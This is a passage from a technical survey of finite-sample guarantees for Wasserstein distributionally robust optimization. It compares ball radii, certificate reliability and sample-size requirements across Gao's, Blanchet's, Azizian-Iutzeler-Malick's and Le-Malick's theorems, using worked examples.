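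The 2019 theorem also requires the cost to be convex in x and twice differentiable, and the expected cost to have curvature in every direction at x⋆. This excludes the linear portfolio cost. If x⋆ lies on the boundary of X, a modified limit holds under further conditions. The result for the shift does not cover the square-root LASSO, because ‖β‖₁ is not differentiable wherever a coefficient is zero. Independence of the samples matters less, since the argument mainly needs a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem, which hold for many time series.

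Except for the LASSO result, these results all assume that the dimension stays fixed as N grows. Proving guarantees at the same rate for a fixed N requires other arguments.

### Covering x⋆ does not bound the cost

Suppose the ball contains a distribution Q under which x⋆ is optimal. Then the robust cost of every decision is at least its expected cost under Q, which is at least E_Q[h(x⋆, ξ)]. Therefore J_N is also at least E_Q[h(x⋆, ξ)]. But the out-of-sample cost is an expectation under P, and the expected cost of x⋆ may be lower under Q than under P.

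For linear and logistic regression, Blanchet and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that J_N is within C/√N of J⋆ with a limiting probability of at least 1 − 2α, for some constant C. This bound still allows J_N to be too low. In their LASSO simulations, J_N was at least 100, the lowest possible expected cost, in 96% to 98% of the runs. These percentages don't measure the certificate's reliability either, because a valid certificate must be at least the expected cost of the fitted coefficients, which can be above 100. With 300 predictors and 350 samples, the fitted coefficients had an average test error of 122.6, so a certificate of 110 would be above the lowest possible cost but would understate that error.

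In the one-predictor regression, the approximation for J_N gives the reliability. For the squared error with normal noise, σ_h = √2 and S(x⋆) = 2|b|. The out-of-sample cost exceeds J⋆ only by an amount of order 1/N, which is negligible here. With the 95% profile radius, the confidence region covers the true slope b 95% of the time whatever its value, but the reliability of the certificate in large samples falls from 99.6% for b = 3 to 97.5% for b = 1 and 61% for b = 0.1. When the slope is small, moving the inputs hardly changes the loss, so the robust cost adds very little to the training error.

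A radius of order 1/√N can give 95% reliability in this example, but with a different constant from the profile radius. For b = 1, this radius is 1.16/√N, slightly less than the profile radius of 1.39/√N. For b = 0.1, it is 11.6/√N, about six times the profile radius for that value of b.

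## Can a radius of order 1/√N be guaranteed for a finite sample in high dimension?

For a bound at a fixed N, it is enough to control the sampling error of the losses that the decision problem can actually produce. At order 1, when the slope-penalty formula is exact, the robust cost is a valid upper bound for every decision at once exactly when

ε ≥ max over x in X of { E_P[h(x, ξ)] − (1/N) Σ h(x, ξ_i) } / Lip(h(x, ·))

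The numerator is how much the training average understates the true expected loss of x. If the maximum ran over every function with a finite Lipschitz constant, then by Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality it would equal W_1(P, P_N), and the rate would again be N^(−1/m). But a decision problem has only one loss function for each setting of its d parameters, and over this much smaller class the maximum can shrink like 1/√N.

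### Linear models

For a portfolio with cost −⟨x, ξ⟩, the ratio is at most the length of the error in the sample mean, which is of order 1/√N for fixed m. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove the same rate for regression and classification with the order-1 Wasserstein distance. Their result applies when a convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant acts on a linear score ⟨β, z⟩ of the features z, and it does not require the ball to contain P.

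The theorem's radius includes a term proportional to m, the number of features, so doubling m takes about four times the data. The theorem also applies only when N ≥ (16m/c)², where c is a constant that depends on the tails of P. If c were 1, ten features would require 25,600 samples and a hundred would require 2.56 million. The 1/√N rate is a large improvement on N^(−1/m), but the guarantee is of little use with only a few hundred samples.

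The theorem in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* also requires the weights β to stay away from zero. Regression with fixed responses needs some such condition because, at β = 0, the loss depends only on the response, and its training average fluctuates by about 1/√N. The penalty εL‖β‖_* is zero there, so no radius makes the bound reliable.

### How steepness limits the sampling error

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Rui Gao, drops the linear structure. In its place, Gao assumes a transportation-information inequality. P satisfies this inequality at order p, with constant τ, if

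W_p(Q, P) ≤ √(τ · KL(Q‖P)) for every distribution Q

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the samples come from P, the probability that they look like draws from Q is roughly exp(−N · KL(Q‖P)). The inequality therefore makes it unlikely that the samples resemble a distribution far from P in transport distance.

At order 1, P satisfies the inequality for some τ exactly when E_P[exp(a‖ξ‖²)] is finite for some a > 0. Every bounded distribution qualifies. For data in a region of diameter D, Gao gives τ = 2D², and Pinsker's inequality gives the smaller value D²/2. Normal distributions also qualify, and with Euclidean distance the standard normal has τ = 2 in any dimension. The condition is somewhat stronger than the light-tail assumption of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, which also allows tails that decay like exp(−‖ξ‖^1.5).

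The order-2 inequality is more restrictive. It holds for distributions with a strongly log-concave density and for suitable mixtures of them, but not for the distribution P of a fair coin with values 0 and 1. If Q gives the value 1 a probability of 1/2 + δ, then W_2(Q, P) = √δ while the divergence is about 2δ², so no single τ works for every small δ. The inequality also fails whenever the data fall into separate clumps, so the order-2 results exclude binary features.

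The bound for a single loss ℓ with Lipschitz constant L takes only a few lines at order 1. Let g(ξ) = E_P[ℓ] − ℓ(ξ), which has mean zero. For s > 0, let Q be the distribution that reweights P in proportion to exp(s·g). The definition of the divergence gives

log E_P[exp(s·g)] = s·E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P)

Since g has mean zero under P and Lipschitz constant L, E_Q[g] is at most L·W_1(Q, P), and hence at most L√(τ · KL(Q‖P)). The right-hand side is therefore at most sL√(τ · KL) − KL, and this never exceeds s²L²τ/4, whatever the divergence. For N independent samples, Markov's inequality then gives

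Prob{ average of g ≥ r } ≤ exp(−Nsr + Ns²L²τ/4)

The best choice is s = 2r/(τL²), which makes the bound exp(−Nr²/(τL²)). If we set this equal to exp(−t), we find that with probability at least 1 − exp(−t)

E_P[ℓ] ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓ(ξ_i) + √(τt/N) · L

When the slope-penalty formula is exact, the right-hand side is the robust cost at radius √(τt/N). Gao credits this version to Bobkov and Götze (1999) and proves a more general one for all orders from 1 to 2. At order 2, if the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant H, the root-mean-square gradient under P replaces L, and the bound gains a term Hτt/N. The root-mean-square gradient is never larger than L and can be much smaller.

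For standard normal data and t = 3 (95% reliability), the radius is 0.077 with a thousand samples. A linear cost would require a radius of 0.052, so the inequality is only slightly conservative. The radius does not depend on the dimension m, because τ = 2 for every m.

### From one loss to a class of losses

The one-loss bound assumes that ℓ does not depend on the data. An optimiser uses the data to choose ℓ, so the bound must hold for all candidate losses at once. For K candidates, the failure probabilities add up to at most K·exp(−t), and replacing t by t + log K restores the original reliability. In the ten-asset example with 25 months of data, this gives a radius of 0.65. The exact value for 95% reliability was 0.51, while a ball that contains P must have a radius of at least 0.83. With 1,000 assets, the radius from the bound rises only to 0.89.

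For infinitely many candidates, the standard device is a grid. Suppose that the losses vary smoothly with d parameters, which lie in a region of diameter D. About (1 + 2DN)^d grid points are enough to bring every parameter vector within 1/N of one of them. The union bound covers the grid points, and moving from any other loss to its nearest grid point adds an error of order 1/N. The radius is then

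ε = √( τ(t + d·log(1 + 2DN)) / N )

With ten parameters, D = 1, τ = 2 and t = 3, this is 0.40 for a thousand samples and 0.017 for a million. For m = 10, the same increase in N only halves the containment radius.

Gao applies the grid argument to a newsvendor who sets the order as a linear function of features such as price or season. Here the robust penalty can fall short of the full Lipschitz penalty, so the radius must be multiplied by the ratio of the larger unit cost to the smaller one, which is nine if a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold copy. Gao reports that *Generalization bounds for (Wasserstein) robust optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) develops this approach for losses whose robust penalty stays within constant multiples of the Lipschitz penalty, and extends the results to some non-smooth losses.

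The grid counts parameters even when they add little flexibility. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility directly. Give each sample a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the loss in the class that correlates best with the signs. The complexity is the expected value of the best (1/N) Σ σ_i ℓ(ξ_i). On average over training sets, the largest gap between true and training cost in the class is at most twice this number. For linear functions ⟨β, z⟩ with ‖β‖₂ ≤ s, the complexity is

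s · E‖(1/N) Σ σ_i z_i‖₂ ≤ s · √(E‖z‖₂² / N)

which contains the mean squared length of the features and no count of parameters. Applying a loss with Lipschitz constant L to the score multiplies this by at most L.

The complexity of the whole class reflects its steepest losses, so a bound based on it can exceed the small robust penalty on a flat loss. Gao therefore localises the argument by sorting the losses into bands by steepness, each covering a factor of two, and bounding the error separately in each band. About ½ log₂ N bands, plus a constant, are enough, because the remaining losses are so flat that they contribute an error of only 1/N. The resulting bound scales with each loss's own Lipschitz constant.

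For order 1, the final theorem requires the transportation-information inequality, a common upper limit on the Lipschitz constants, and losses that approach their steepest slope far from the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − (number of bands) · exp(−t), every loss in the class satisfies

E_P[ℓ] ≤ robust cost of ℓ + 4r + 2/N

when the radius is

ε = 2√(τt/N) + √(4r + 2/N)

Here r is the value at which the complexity of the losses with squared Lipschitz constant at most r equals r. For linear functions, r = E‖z‖₂²/N. Whenever r is of order 1/N, the radius is of order 1/√N up to logarithmic factors, and the remainder 4r + 2/N is of order 1/N. The certificate with this guarantee is therefore J_N plus the remainder, unless further conditions allow a slightly larger radius that makes adding the remainder unnecessary.

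At order 2, the penalty under P involves an unknown gradient, and Gao needs further conditions to replace it with the gradient at the samples. One version of these conditions assumes that each loss's gradient is nowhere much larger than its root-mean-square value.

These bounds become vacuous when the complexity of the class does not shrink with N. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds the error without a Rademacher term or a Lipschitz constant, and suggests using this bound for some networks with very many parameters. But the bound requires a transport budget that again shrinks like N^(−1/m).

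### Is the bound dimension-free?

Consider a linear classifier with label y = ±1, features z and loss ℓ(y⟨β, z⟩), where ‖β‖₂ ≤ 1 and ℓ has Lipschitz constant 1. The hinge and logistic losses are examples. The loss depends on the data only through the vector v = yz, which has the same length as z. Gao's result for this problem is

ε = 2√(τt/N) + 2√(4D/N + 2/N)

with remainder 4D/N + 2/N, where D is an upper bound on E‖z‖₂². Gao calls both the radius and the remainder dimension-independent, and indeed m does not appear in either formula. However, for standard normal features the mean squared length is m, so D must be at least m. (Gao obtains τ from the same exponential moment as D, which makes τ grow with m as well. For standard normal v it can stay at 2.)

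The table below evaluates the formula for standard normal v, with D = m, τ = 2 and 95% reliability. The last column gives the radius that the linear cost ⟨β, v⟩ requires for the same reliability if there is no remainder.

| Dimension m | Samples N | Gao's radius | Remainder | Required for a linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.042 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
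| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.033 |

A better proof cannot remove the growth with m. For the linear cost, the robust problem minimises ⟨β, v̄⟩ + ε‖β‖₂, where v̄ is the sample mean. If ε is below ‖v̄‖₂, the robust decision points opposite to v̄ and its certificate is negative, although every β has a true cost of zero. The radius must therefore be at least ‖v̄‖₂, which is about √(m/N). Gao's radius is four to five times larger than required here, but it scales correctly with both m and N.

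Rescaling the features doesn't improve the bound. If we divide every feature vector by √m, its mean squared length becomes 1, but the weights must grow by √m to produce the same scores, and the penalty ε‖β‖₂ is unchanged. The bound improves only when the data vary mainly in a few directions, or when small weights suffice for good predictions. Even in the unfavourable case, √(m/N) is far better than N^(−1/m), though it requires N to be large compared with m, as classical regression does.

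Gao states the example for regression with fixed responses too, but I think it fails there. At β = 0 both the penalty and its robust counterpart vanish, so only a remainder of order 1/N is left to cover a fluctuation of order 1/√N in the average of ℓ(−y). Gao checks the transportation-information inequality only for the features, but random sampling also changes the mix of responses. Letting the responses move fixes this, because the loss then has a positive slope in the response even at β = 0.

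In the portfolio example, the radius has a stronger but less visible dependence on the dimension. For an investor who minimises variance plus a multiple of the average loss, Gao's order-2 radius contains the term √(E‖ξ‖₂⁴ / (ζN)), where ζ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. With m independent standard normal returns, E‖ξ‖₂⁴ = m² + 2m, so the term grows like m/√N. For a hundred assets and a thousand samples, it is already about 3.2.

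Gao also treats a network with one hidden layer and a penalty on its gradient. The radius is about √(d₂/N), where d₂ is the number of hidden units. This result requires, among other conditions, orthonormal first-layer weights and an outer loss whose slope is bounded away from zero.

### How much worse than the best decision?

A certificate bounds the cost of the robust decision x_N but does not compare it with the lowest achievable cost. Gao obtains this comparison by writing the excess cost E_P[h(x_N, ξ)] − J⋆ as the sum of four differences:

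1. The true cost of x_N minus its robust cost J_N. By the theorem, this is at most the remainder.
2. J_N minus the robust cost of x⋆. This is at most zero, because x_N minimises the robust cost.
3. The robust cost of x⋆ minus its training average. This is the penalty, about ε times the variation of the loss at x⋆.
4. The training average of x⋆ minus its true cost J⋆. Since x⋆ is fixed, this is an ordinary sampling error of order 1/√N.

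With a radius of order 1/√N, the excess cost is therefore at most of order 1/√N, up to logarithms. The penalty term depends only on the steepness of the loss at x⋆. The corresponding argument for sample averaging requires a bound on the error at whichever decision the data select, and the loss there may be much steeper. This comparison favours the robust method when a good decision with low sensitivity exists, but it compares upper bounds rather than actual costs.

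The bound can also be loose. In the smooth regression with one predictor, the excess cost at a radius of order 1/√N was only of order 1/N. Gao adds that if the expected cost grows quadratically around x⋆, then x_N lies within about 1/√N of x⋆. This rate appears to be missing a square root, since an excess cost of order 1/√N bounds the squared distance by that order, and so the distance by order N^(−1/4). For smooth problems of fixed dimension, the limit theorems of Blanchet and colleagues give a distance of order 1/√N.

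### Other orders and risk measures

Gao's proof depends on the objective being an expectation. Many investors care instead about the average loss in the worst 5% of months, which is not the expectation of any fixed function of the loss. Wu, Li and Mao, in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, cover such objectives when the decision enters through a linear score ⟨β, ξ⟩.

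Their main tool is a projection onto the score. Changing the score by δ requires moving ξ by at least δ/‖β‖_*, and a move of that length in the right direction is enough. So as Q ranges over the m-dimensional ball of radius ε, the distribution of the score ranges over exactly the one-dimensional ball of radius ε‖β‖_* around the N training scores. If this one-dimensional ball contains the true distribution of the score, the bound holds for any measure of risk. This is the containment argument of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn with m = 1, for which the order-1 Wasserstein radius scales as 1/√N.

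This first theorem holds for a fixed β. In their 2022 text, Wu and colleagues then substitute the robust decision for β and state the same reliability for it. This step is invalid because the robust decision depends on the training set, and ignoring such dependence produces the optimiser's curse. Their later theorems do guarantee the chosen decision, using a grid as Gao does. These theorems have a radius of order √(m·log N/N) and a remainder of order 1/N, and they require the risk measure to change in a controlled way when the scores do.

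The text also wrongly claims the 1/√N rate for every order. It applies Fournier and Guillin's inequality to the order-p Wasserstein distance, but the inequality concerns that distance raised to the power p. The argument therefore gives a rate of N^(−1/(2p)), which is N^(−1/4) at order 2. This slower rate cannot be improved in general, because a score that is 0 or 1 with equal probability attains it.

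The constants depend on an exponential moment of ‖ξ‖, which grows with the dimension for data such as standard normal vectors. For a fixed β, this dependence seems avoidable, since only the tails of the score matter.

### Quantile regression

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, get the 1/√N rate at every order for the quantile regression loss. Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of the response, such as the level that demand exceeds only 10% of the time. For the α-quantile, the loss is α per unit when the prediction is too low and 1 − α per unit when it is too high, which is the same form as the newsvendor's cost.

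They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the robust cost bounds the true expected loss for all coefficients and intercepts at once, without a remainder. Exponential moments are unnecessary. It is enough that the features and response together have a finite moment of some order s > 2. With d features, the radius is

ε = c · (log(2N + 1))^(1/s) / √N

where c contains the factor max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α), the term 360√(d + 2), and further terms that depend on η and the moment.

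The order of the Wasserstein ball doesn't matter here because the loss rises on both sides of the fitted line. Suppose that each sample can move by at most ε, which is a stricter limit than the ball of any finite order imposes. Pushing each sample away from the fitted line still raises every individual loss by at least min(α, 1 − α) · ε‖(β, −1)‖_*. The sampling error is at most proportional to max(α, 1 − α) · ‖(β, −1)‖_*, so c contains the ratio of max(α, 1 − α) to min(α, 1 − α). Because the responses can move, the norm of (β, −1) never approaches zero, which removes the difficulty at β = 0. The argument would fail for the hinge loss because it is flat on one side.

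Zhang and colleagues also measured how large the radius has to be. They simulated regressions with 30 features and normal noise, using the order-2 Wasserstein distance based on Euclidean distance. Training sets ranged from 10 to 10,000 samples, with 100 repetitions at each size. They searched a grid of radii from 0.001 to 2.0 and recorded the average radius that five-fold cross-validation chose, the average radius with the lowest test loss, and the smallest radius at which the certificate was valid in at least 95% of the repetitions. All three shrank at a rate close to 1/√N.

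The experiment supports the 1/√N rate but not the theorem's constant. With 30 features, 360√(d + 2) is about 2,036, so even for the median, where the ratio in c equals 1, the theorem's radius at 10,000 samples is at least 20. The largest radius on the grid was 2.0, and the theorem's radius cannot fall to that value until N exceeds a million. The experiment also kept the number of features fixed, so it does not test how the required radius grows with dimension.

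## Can the bound hold with no error term, and does it cover a changed test distribution?

Gao's bound for general classes of losses has a remainder. An exact bound has none. With high probability,

E_P[ℓ] ≤ robust cost of ℓ, for every loss ℓ in the class

and the number that the optimiser minimises is itself the certificate. Sample averaging can't offer this, because even for a fixed decision the training average falls below the true cost in roughly half of all training sets. The containment argument does give exact bounds, but at a radius of order N^(−1/m). For quantile regression, exact bounds hold at a radius of order 1/√N. Two papers from Grenoble extend exact bounds that avoid the curse of dimensionality to much broader classes of losses.

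### Two exact theorems

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, work at order 2 with Euclidean distance. They assume that the possible values of ξ form a closed, bounded and convex set, and that P keeps some distance from its edge. The losses must be twice differentiable, with common limits on their values and derivatives. Finally, the root-mean-square gradient under P must stay above some positive number across the whole class. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the exact bound holds for every loss in the class if the radius is at least

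C · √((1 + log(1/δ)) / N)

and below a positive limit that does not depend on N. The constant C depends on P and the class.

Azizian and colleagues need no remainder because their condition on the gradient excludes very flat losses. At order 2 the penalty is about ε times the root-mean-square gradient, so a loss that is flat wherever there are data gets almost no penalty to cover its sampling error. Gao's bound covers such losses with a remainder.

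Their main theorem also replaces the unspecified upper limit on the radius with about half the critical radius, which the next part defines. This requires the further assumption that, at any given distance from its highest points, every loss in the class falls short of its maximum by at least the same margin. Some simple problems violate this. Suppose ξ lies between 0 and 1 and the loss for an estimate x is (ξ − x)². If x is just below 1/2, the loss is highest at ξ = 1 but almost as high at ξ = 0, which is as far from 1 as possible. The version with the unspecified limit still applies to this problem.

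Le and Malick, in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, need neither derivatives nor Euclidean distance. The values of ξ can be numbers, categories or a mixture, as long as they form a compact space. The transport cost c(ξ, ξ′) can be any continuous function that is zero only between identical points. The losses must be continuous and form a compact class with finite Dudley entropy. This entropy measures how many clearly different losses the class contains at each level of resolution, and for smoothly parametrised losses it grows like the square root of the number of parameters. The theorem therefore covers the hinge loss, k-means clustering and neural networks with the activation function max(0, ·), none of which is differentiable everywhere. Because the transport cost has to be finite, labels in a classification problem must be able to change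 at some price. (Logistic regression with fixed labels still fits, because its loss depends only on the product of label and features.)

The theorem limits the transport budget b, which is ε^p when the cost is the p-th power of a distance. If the critical budget b_crit is positive, there is a number λ_low > 0 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust cost of every loss in the class is at least its true expected cost whenever

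b > C₁/√N and N > 16(C₁ + C₂)² / b_crit²

The constants are

C₁ = 48(F + 1/λ_low)(I + 2/λ_low) + (2F/λ_low)√(2 log(2/δ))

C₂ = 96·I/λ_low + (4F/λ_low)√(2 log(4/δ))

where F is the largest absolute value of any loss and I is the Dudley entropy.

### The critical radius

For a given loss, the worst-case expected loss first reaches its maximum when the budget equals the average transport cost of moving all the mass of P to the nearest points where that loss is highest. The critical budget is the smallest such budget over all losses in the class, and the critical radius is the same quantity expressed as a distance.

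Suppose ξ is uniform between 0 and 1, and an estimate x in the same range has cost |ξ − x|. If x is below 1/2, the cost is highest at ξ = 1, and the average distance to that point is 1/2. If x = 1/2, the cost is equally high at both ends, so each point can move to the nearer end, and the average distance is 1/4. The critical radius at order 1 is therefore 0.25. At that radius, the robust cost of x = 1/2 around P is 0.5, although its true expected cost is 0.25. Increasing the radius further doesn't change the robust cost. A certificate of 0.5 is valid but trivial, because the cost of this estimate can never exceed 0.5.

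A model that fits the true distribution perfectly can violate the assumptions of both theorems. Suppose that the response y always equals the input z, and that the class contains the squared-error loss of the prediction "y = z". This loss and its gradient are zero at every point that P can produce, which violates the gradient condition of Azizian and colleagues. Whether the model also violates Le and Malick's assumption of a positive critical radius depends on which values the modeller declares possible. If only pairs with y = z are possible, the loss is zero everywhere, so every point maximises it and the critical radius is zero. If other pairs are possible, the loss is positive at some of them and the critical radius need not be zero. Le and Malick prove that when P spreads over the whole space of possible values, the critical radius is zero exactly when the class contains a constant loss.

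They consider a perfect fit to the true distribution unrealistic, which seems fair for noisy data. A perfect fit to the training data, which large networks often achieve, is not a problem. But the loss can also be constant without a perfect fit. A logistic classifier with all its weights at zero has a loss of log 2 whatever the data, so the set of allowed weights has to exclude a region around zero. The same is true of a neural network classifier with the usual logarithmic loss, if its last layer can be zero.

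In the example with y = z, the exclusion comes from the proof. Suppose the input and response can take any values and both can move. At order 2 with Euclidean distance, the robust cost of a slope θ is (|1 − θ|s + ε√(1 + θ²))², where s is the root-mean-square input in the training data. The true cost is (1 − θ)²σ², where σ is the root-mean-square input under P. The bound then holds for all slopes at once, including the perfect one, whenever ε is at least √2(σ − s), which is of order 1/√N.

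### How sampling error becomes a smaller radius

Le and Malick's proof starts from the dual formula. For a loss ℓ and a multiplier λ, let φ_λ(ξ_i) be the highest value of ℓ(ξ) − λc(ξ_i, ξ) over all possible ξ. Then

robust cost = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λb + (1/N) Σ φ_λ(ξ_i) }

Replacing the sample average with the expectation E_P[φ_λ] gives the robust cost around the true distribution. The proof compares the two formulas in three steps.

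**The multiplier stays away from zero.** At λ = 0, transport carries no penalty, so all mass moves to the highest points of the loss. The average transport cost of this move under P is at least b_crit, by the definition of the critical budget. As λ rises, the worst-case moves have lower transport cost. Le and Malick show that for λ up to some positive number 2λ_low, the average cost is still at least b_crit/4 for every loss in the class. This is the hardest part of the proof because the moves can jump when λ changes slightly, and it requires the class to be compact. A budget below b_crit/4 is too small to allow such moves, so the best λ under P is at least 2λ_low.

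The same must hold for the training data. The expression in braces is convex in λ, so if it is no higher at 2λ_low than at λ_low, its minimum lies at λ_low or above. Sampling error changes the slope between these two points by at most C₂/√N with high probability, so b ≤ b_crit/4 − C₂/√N is enough.

**The sampling error is at most proportional to λ.** The next step bounds the difference between E_P[φ_λ] and the training average of φ_λ, divided by λ, for all losses and all λ ≥ λ_low at once. This range of λ is infinite, but with μ = 1/λ

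φ_λ(ξ_i)/λ = max over ξ of [μℓ(ξ) − c(ξ_i, ξ)]

and μ only ranges between 0 and 1/λ_low. The right-hand side is bounded, and it changes little when μ or ℓ changes little. A standard inequality for such families then limits the difference to C₁/√N.

**The error reduces the budget.** For every λ ≥ λ_low we now have

λb + (1/N) Σ φ_λ(ξ_i) ≥ λ(b − C₁/√N) + E_P[φ_λ]

After minimising both sides over λ, the left side is the robust cost on the training data, and the right side is at least the robust cost around P with the smaller budget b − C₁/√N. If this budget is not negative, P is among the distributions it allows, so the robust cost around P is at least the true expected cost. An error added to the loss would remain after the minimisation, but an error proportional to λ only reduces the budget. The condition on N ensures that some budgets lie between C₁/√N and b_crit/4 − C₂/√N. Larger budgets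 are also covered, because the robust cost never falls as the budget grows.

The argument also works with P and the training data swapped. For budgets b up to b_crit/4 − C₁/√N, the robust cost on the training data is at most the robust cost around P with budget b + C₁/√N. If the losses have a common Lipschitz constant L and the transport cost is the p-th power of the distance, the robust cost on the training data therefore exceeds the true expected cost by at most L(b + C₁/√N)^(1/p).

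### Distance or transport cost?

Both papers advertise a radius of order 1/√N, but they use different units. Le and Malick's radius is a transport cost. If the cost is the squared distance, then b = ε², and their condition becomes

ε > √C₁ · N^(−1/4)

Azizian and colleagues define their radius as the square root of half the average squared distance. This differs from ε only by a factor of √2, so their rate of 1/√N already applies to distance. If all constants were 1, a million samples would allow a radius of 0.001 at their rate and 0.032 at Le and Malick's. At order 1, transport cost and distance are the same, and Le and Malick's condition on ε also scales as 1/√N.

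The slower rate comes from the lower bound on the multiplier λ. Le and Malick use one λ_low for every budget, but at order 2 the best multiplier grows as the radius ε shrinks. For a small radius it is about G/(2ε), where G is the root-mean-square gradient. With a lower bound on λ of order 1/ε, offsetting the sampling error takes a budget of order ε/√N instead of 1/√N, so a radius of order 1/√N is enough. Azizian and colleagues therefore need G to be bounded away from zero.

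Without that condition, the radius can need to shrink as slowly as N^(−1/4) at order 2. Let P put probability 1/2 on 0 and 1/2 on 1, and let the loss be 0 up to 1/3, rise linearly to 1 at 2/3, and remain at 1. Le and Malick's theorem covers this loss, but its gradient is zero at both 0 and 1. The worst-case distribution within radius ε moves mass from 0 to 2/3, which raises the expected loss by 9ε²/4. In about 5% of training sets, the share of samples at 1 falls short of 1/2 by at least 0.82/√N. A certificate with 95% reliability therefore needs a radius of about 0.6 · N^(−1/4), or 0.019 for a million samples. No proof at Le and Malick's level of generality can give a radius of order 1/√N for squared distance.

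### How many samples does the theorem need?

Azizian and colleagues state their theorem without numerical constants, but Le and Malick's formulas allow a calculation. Suppose that F, I, λ_low and b_crit are all equal to 1, and let δ = 0.05. Then C₁ is about 293 and C₂ about 108, so the theorem requires

N > 16 · (293 + 108)² ≈ 2.6 million

With that many samples, the smallest permitted budget is 0.18. If the transport cost is the squared distance, this budget corresponds to a radius of 0.43, when the critical radius is 1.

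These inputs are illustrative, but an actual problem can give a worse result. For the uniform ξ with cost |ξ − x|, F is 1, the entropy is about 1.07, the critical budget is 0.25, and λ_low can be anything below 1/2. The theorem then requires about 240 million samples to certify an estimate of a median. (The formula for C₁ depends on the unit of loss, although the guarantee does not, and the most favourable unit lowers the number to 170 million.) The permitted radius is 741/√N. The containment argument is easy in one dimension. The expected distance between P and P_N is at most 0.39/√N, and with Weed and Bach's margin a radius of 1.62/√N gives 95% reliability. The theorem's radius is therefore more than 450 times larger than necessary here.

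The calculation shows that the theorem is no use for setting a radius at ordinary sample sizes. Robust certificates may still be valid without millions of samples, since the large constants come from inequalities that hold for any class of losses. In high dimension, the theorem eventually gives a smaller radius than containment requires. With the illustrative constants at order 1, its radius is 293/√N. For the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube, a ball that contains P must have a radius of at least 0.45 · N^(−1/10), which is larger than 293/√N once N exceeds about 11 million.

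The constants don't depend on the dimension of the data, but they do depend on the number of parameters, through the entropy. Deep learning can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but if a network with a million parameters has an entropy of about 1,000 and the other inputs remain at 1, the required sample size rises to hundreds of billions.

The multiplier bound λ_low is often the hardest input to find, because it depends on P and on every loss in the class. Le and Malick estimate it for linear models with squared distance. They assume that the data lie in a ball of diameter D and allow mass to move within a concentric ball of diameter 3D, which makes the critical radius at least D. For linear regression, λ_low is at least 1/2. For logistic regression, their lower bound is the smallest allowed squared length of the weights divided by 8(1 + exp(DΩ)), where Ω is the largest allowed squared length.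 With D = 2 and weights of length up to 2, the divisor is about 24,000. Le and Malick list the constants among the limitations of their work, and suggest that using the structure of specific models, or the fact that an optimiser reaches only a small part of the class, might help.

### Smoothing the worst case

Finding the exact maximum in φ_λ can be hard, and the result is generally not a smooth function of the decision. Entropic regularisation replaces it with the soft maximum

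η · log E[ exp( (ℓ(ξ) − λc(ξ_i, ξ)) / η ) ]

where ξ is drawn at random near ξ_i, for example from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As η goes to zero, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary one. In terms of the original problem, nature now pays a penalty of η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its transport plan and the plan that merely adds this random noise to each sample.

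Azizian and colleagues proved the first generalisation guarantee for this version. It doesn't need the conditions on gradients and highest points, but η and σ must be proportional to the radius, and the bound is no longer exact. The regularised robust cost bounds the expected loss on fresh data with the noise added. For the loss ξ² and noise with mean zero, this is the true expected loss plus σ². Mean-zero noise can't lower the expected value of any convex loss, so for convex losses the bound still covers the true cost, apart from effects at the edge of the space. For other losses, the noise can lower the expected loss, and the true cost could then exceed the bound.

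Le and Malick extend the result to a version that also counts the divergence as part of the transport cost. This version gives an explicit λ_low, but this λ_low shrinks exponentially in F/η. For losses up to 1 and η = 0.1, the exponential factor is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The budget must also exceed the average transport cost of the noise, so it can shrink as N grows only if the noise does too.

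### A radius that does not shrink

In the exact theorems, the radius can stay fixed as the sample size N grows. If the training and test distributions are the same, this only adds bias, but if they differ, the part of the radius not needed to cover sampling error protects against the difference.

The idea is older than the exact bounds. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, kept the radius fixed and judged a model by its worst expected loss in a ball around P. They bounded the gap between the learned model and the best one by this measure. However, as *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) points out, the bound becomes infinite as the radius ε goes to zero, because one error term contains the factor ε^(−(p−1)). At order p = 2, a radius ten times smaller makes that term ten times larger. Lee and Raginsky later removed the problem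 by assuming that the losses are Lipschitz, but the new bound does not depend on the radius, so setting ε = 0 does not recover the usual bound for sample averaging.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, wanted to protect neural networks against small, deliberate changes to their inputs. They fix the multiplier λ instead of the radius, and train the network on the worst perturbation of each sample under that penalty. If the gradient of the loss changes slowly enough compared with λ, finding this perturbation is a concave problem, which a few gradient steps can nearly solve. With the squared distance as transport cost, the dual formula gives, for every distribution Q within ε of P,

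E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λε² + E_P[φ_λ]

The training average of φ_λ estimates the last term, which gives a computable certificate for the true distribution and distributions near it. But the certificate is valid only after adding the sampling error, and Azizian and colleagues object that such error terms are not negligible.

Their own theorem needs no such term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust cost at radius ε is at least the expected loss under every distribution Q with

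W₂(P, Q)² ≤ ε(ε − ε_N)

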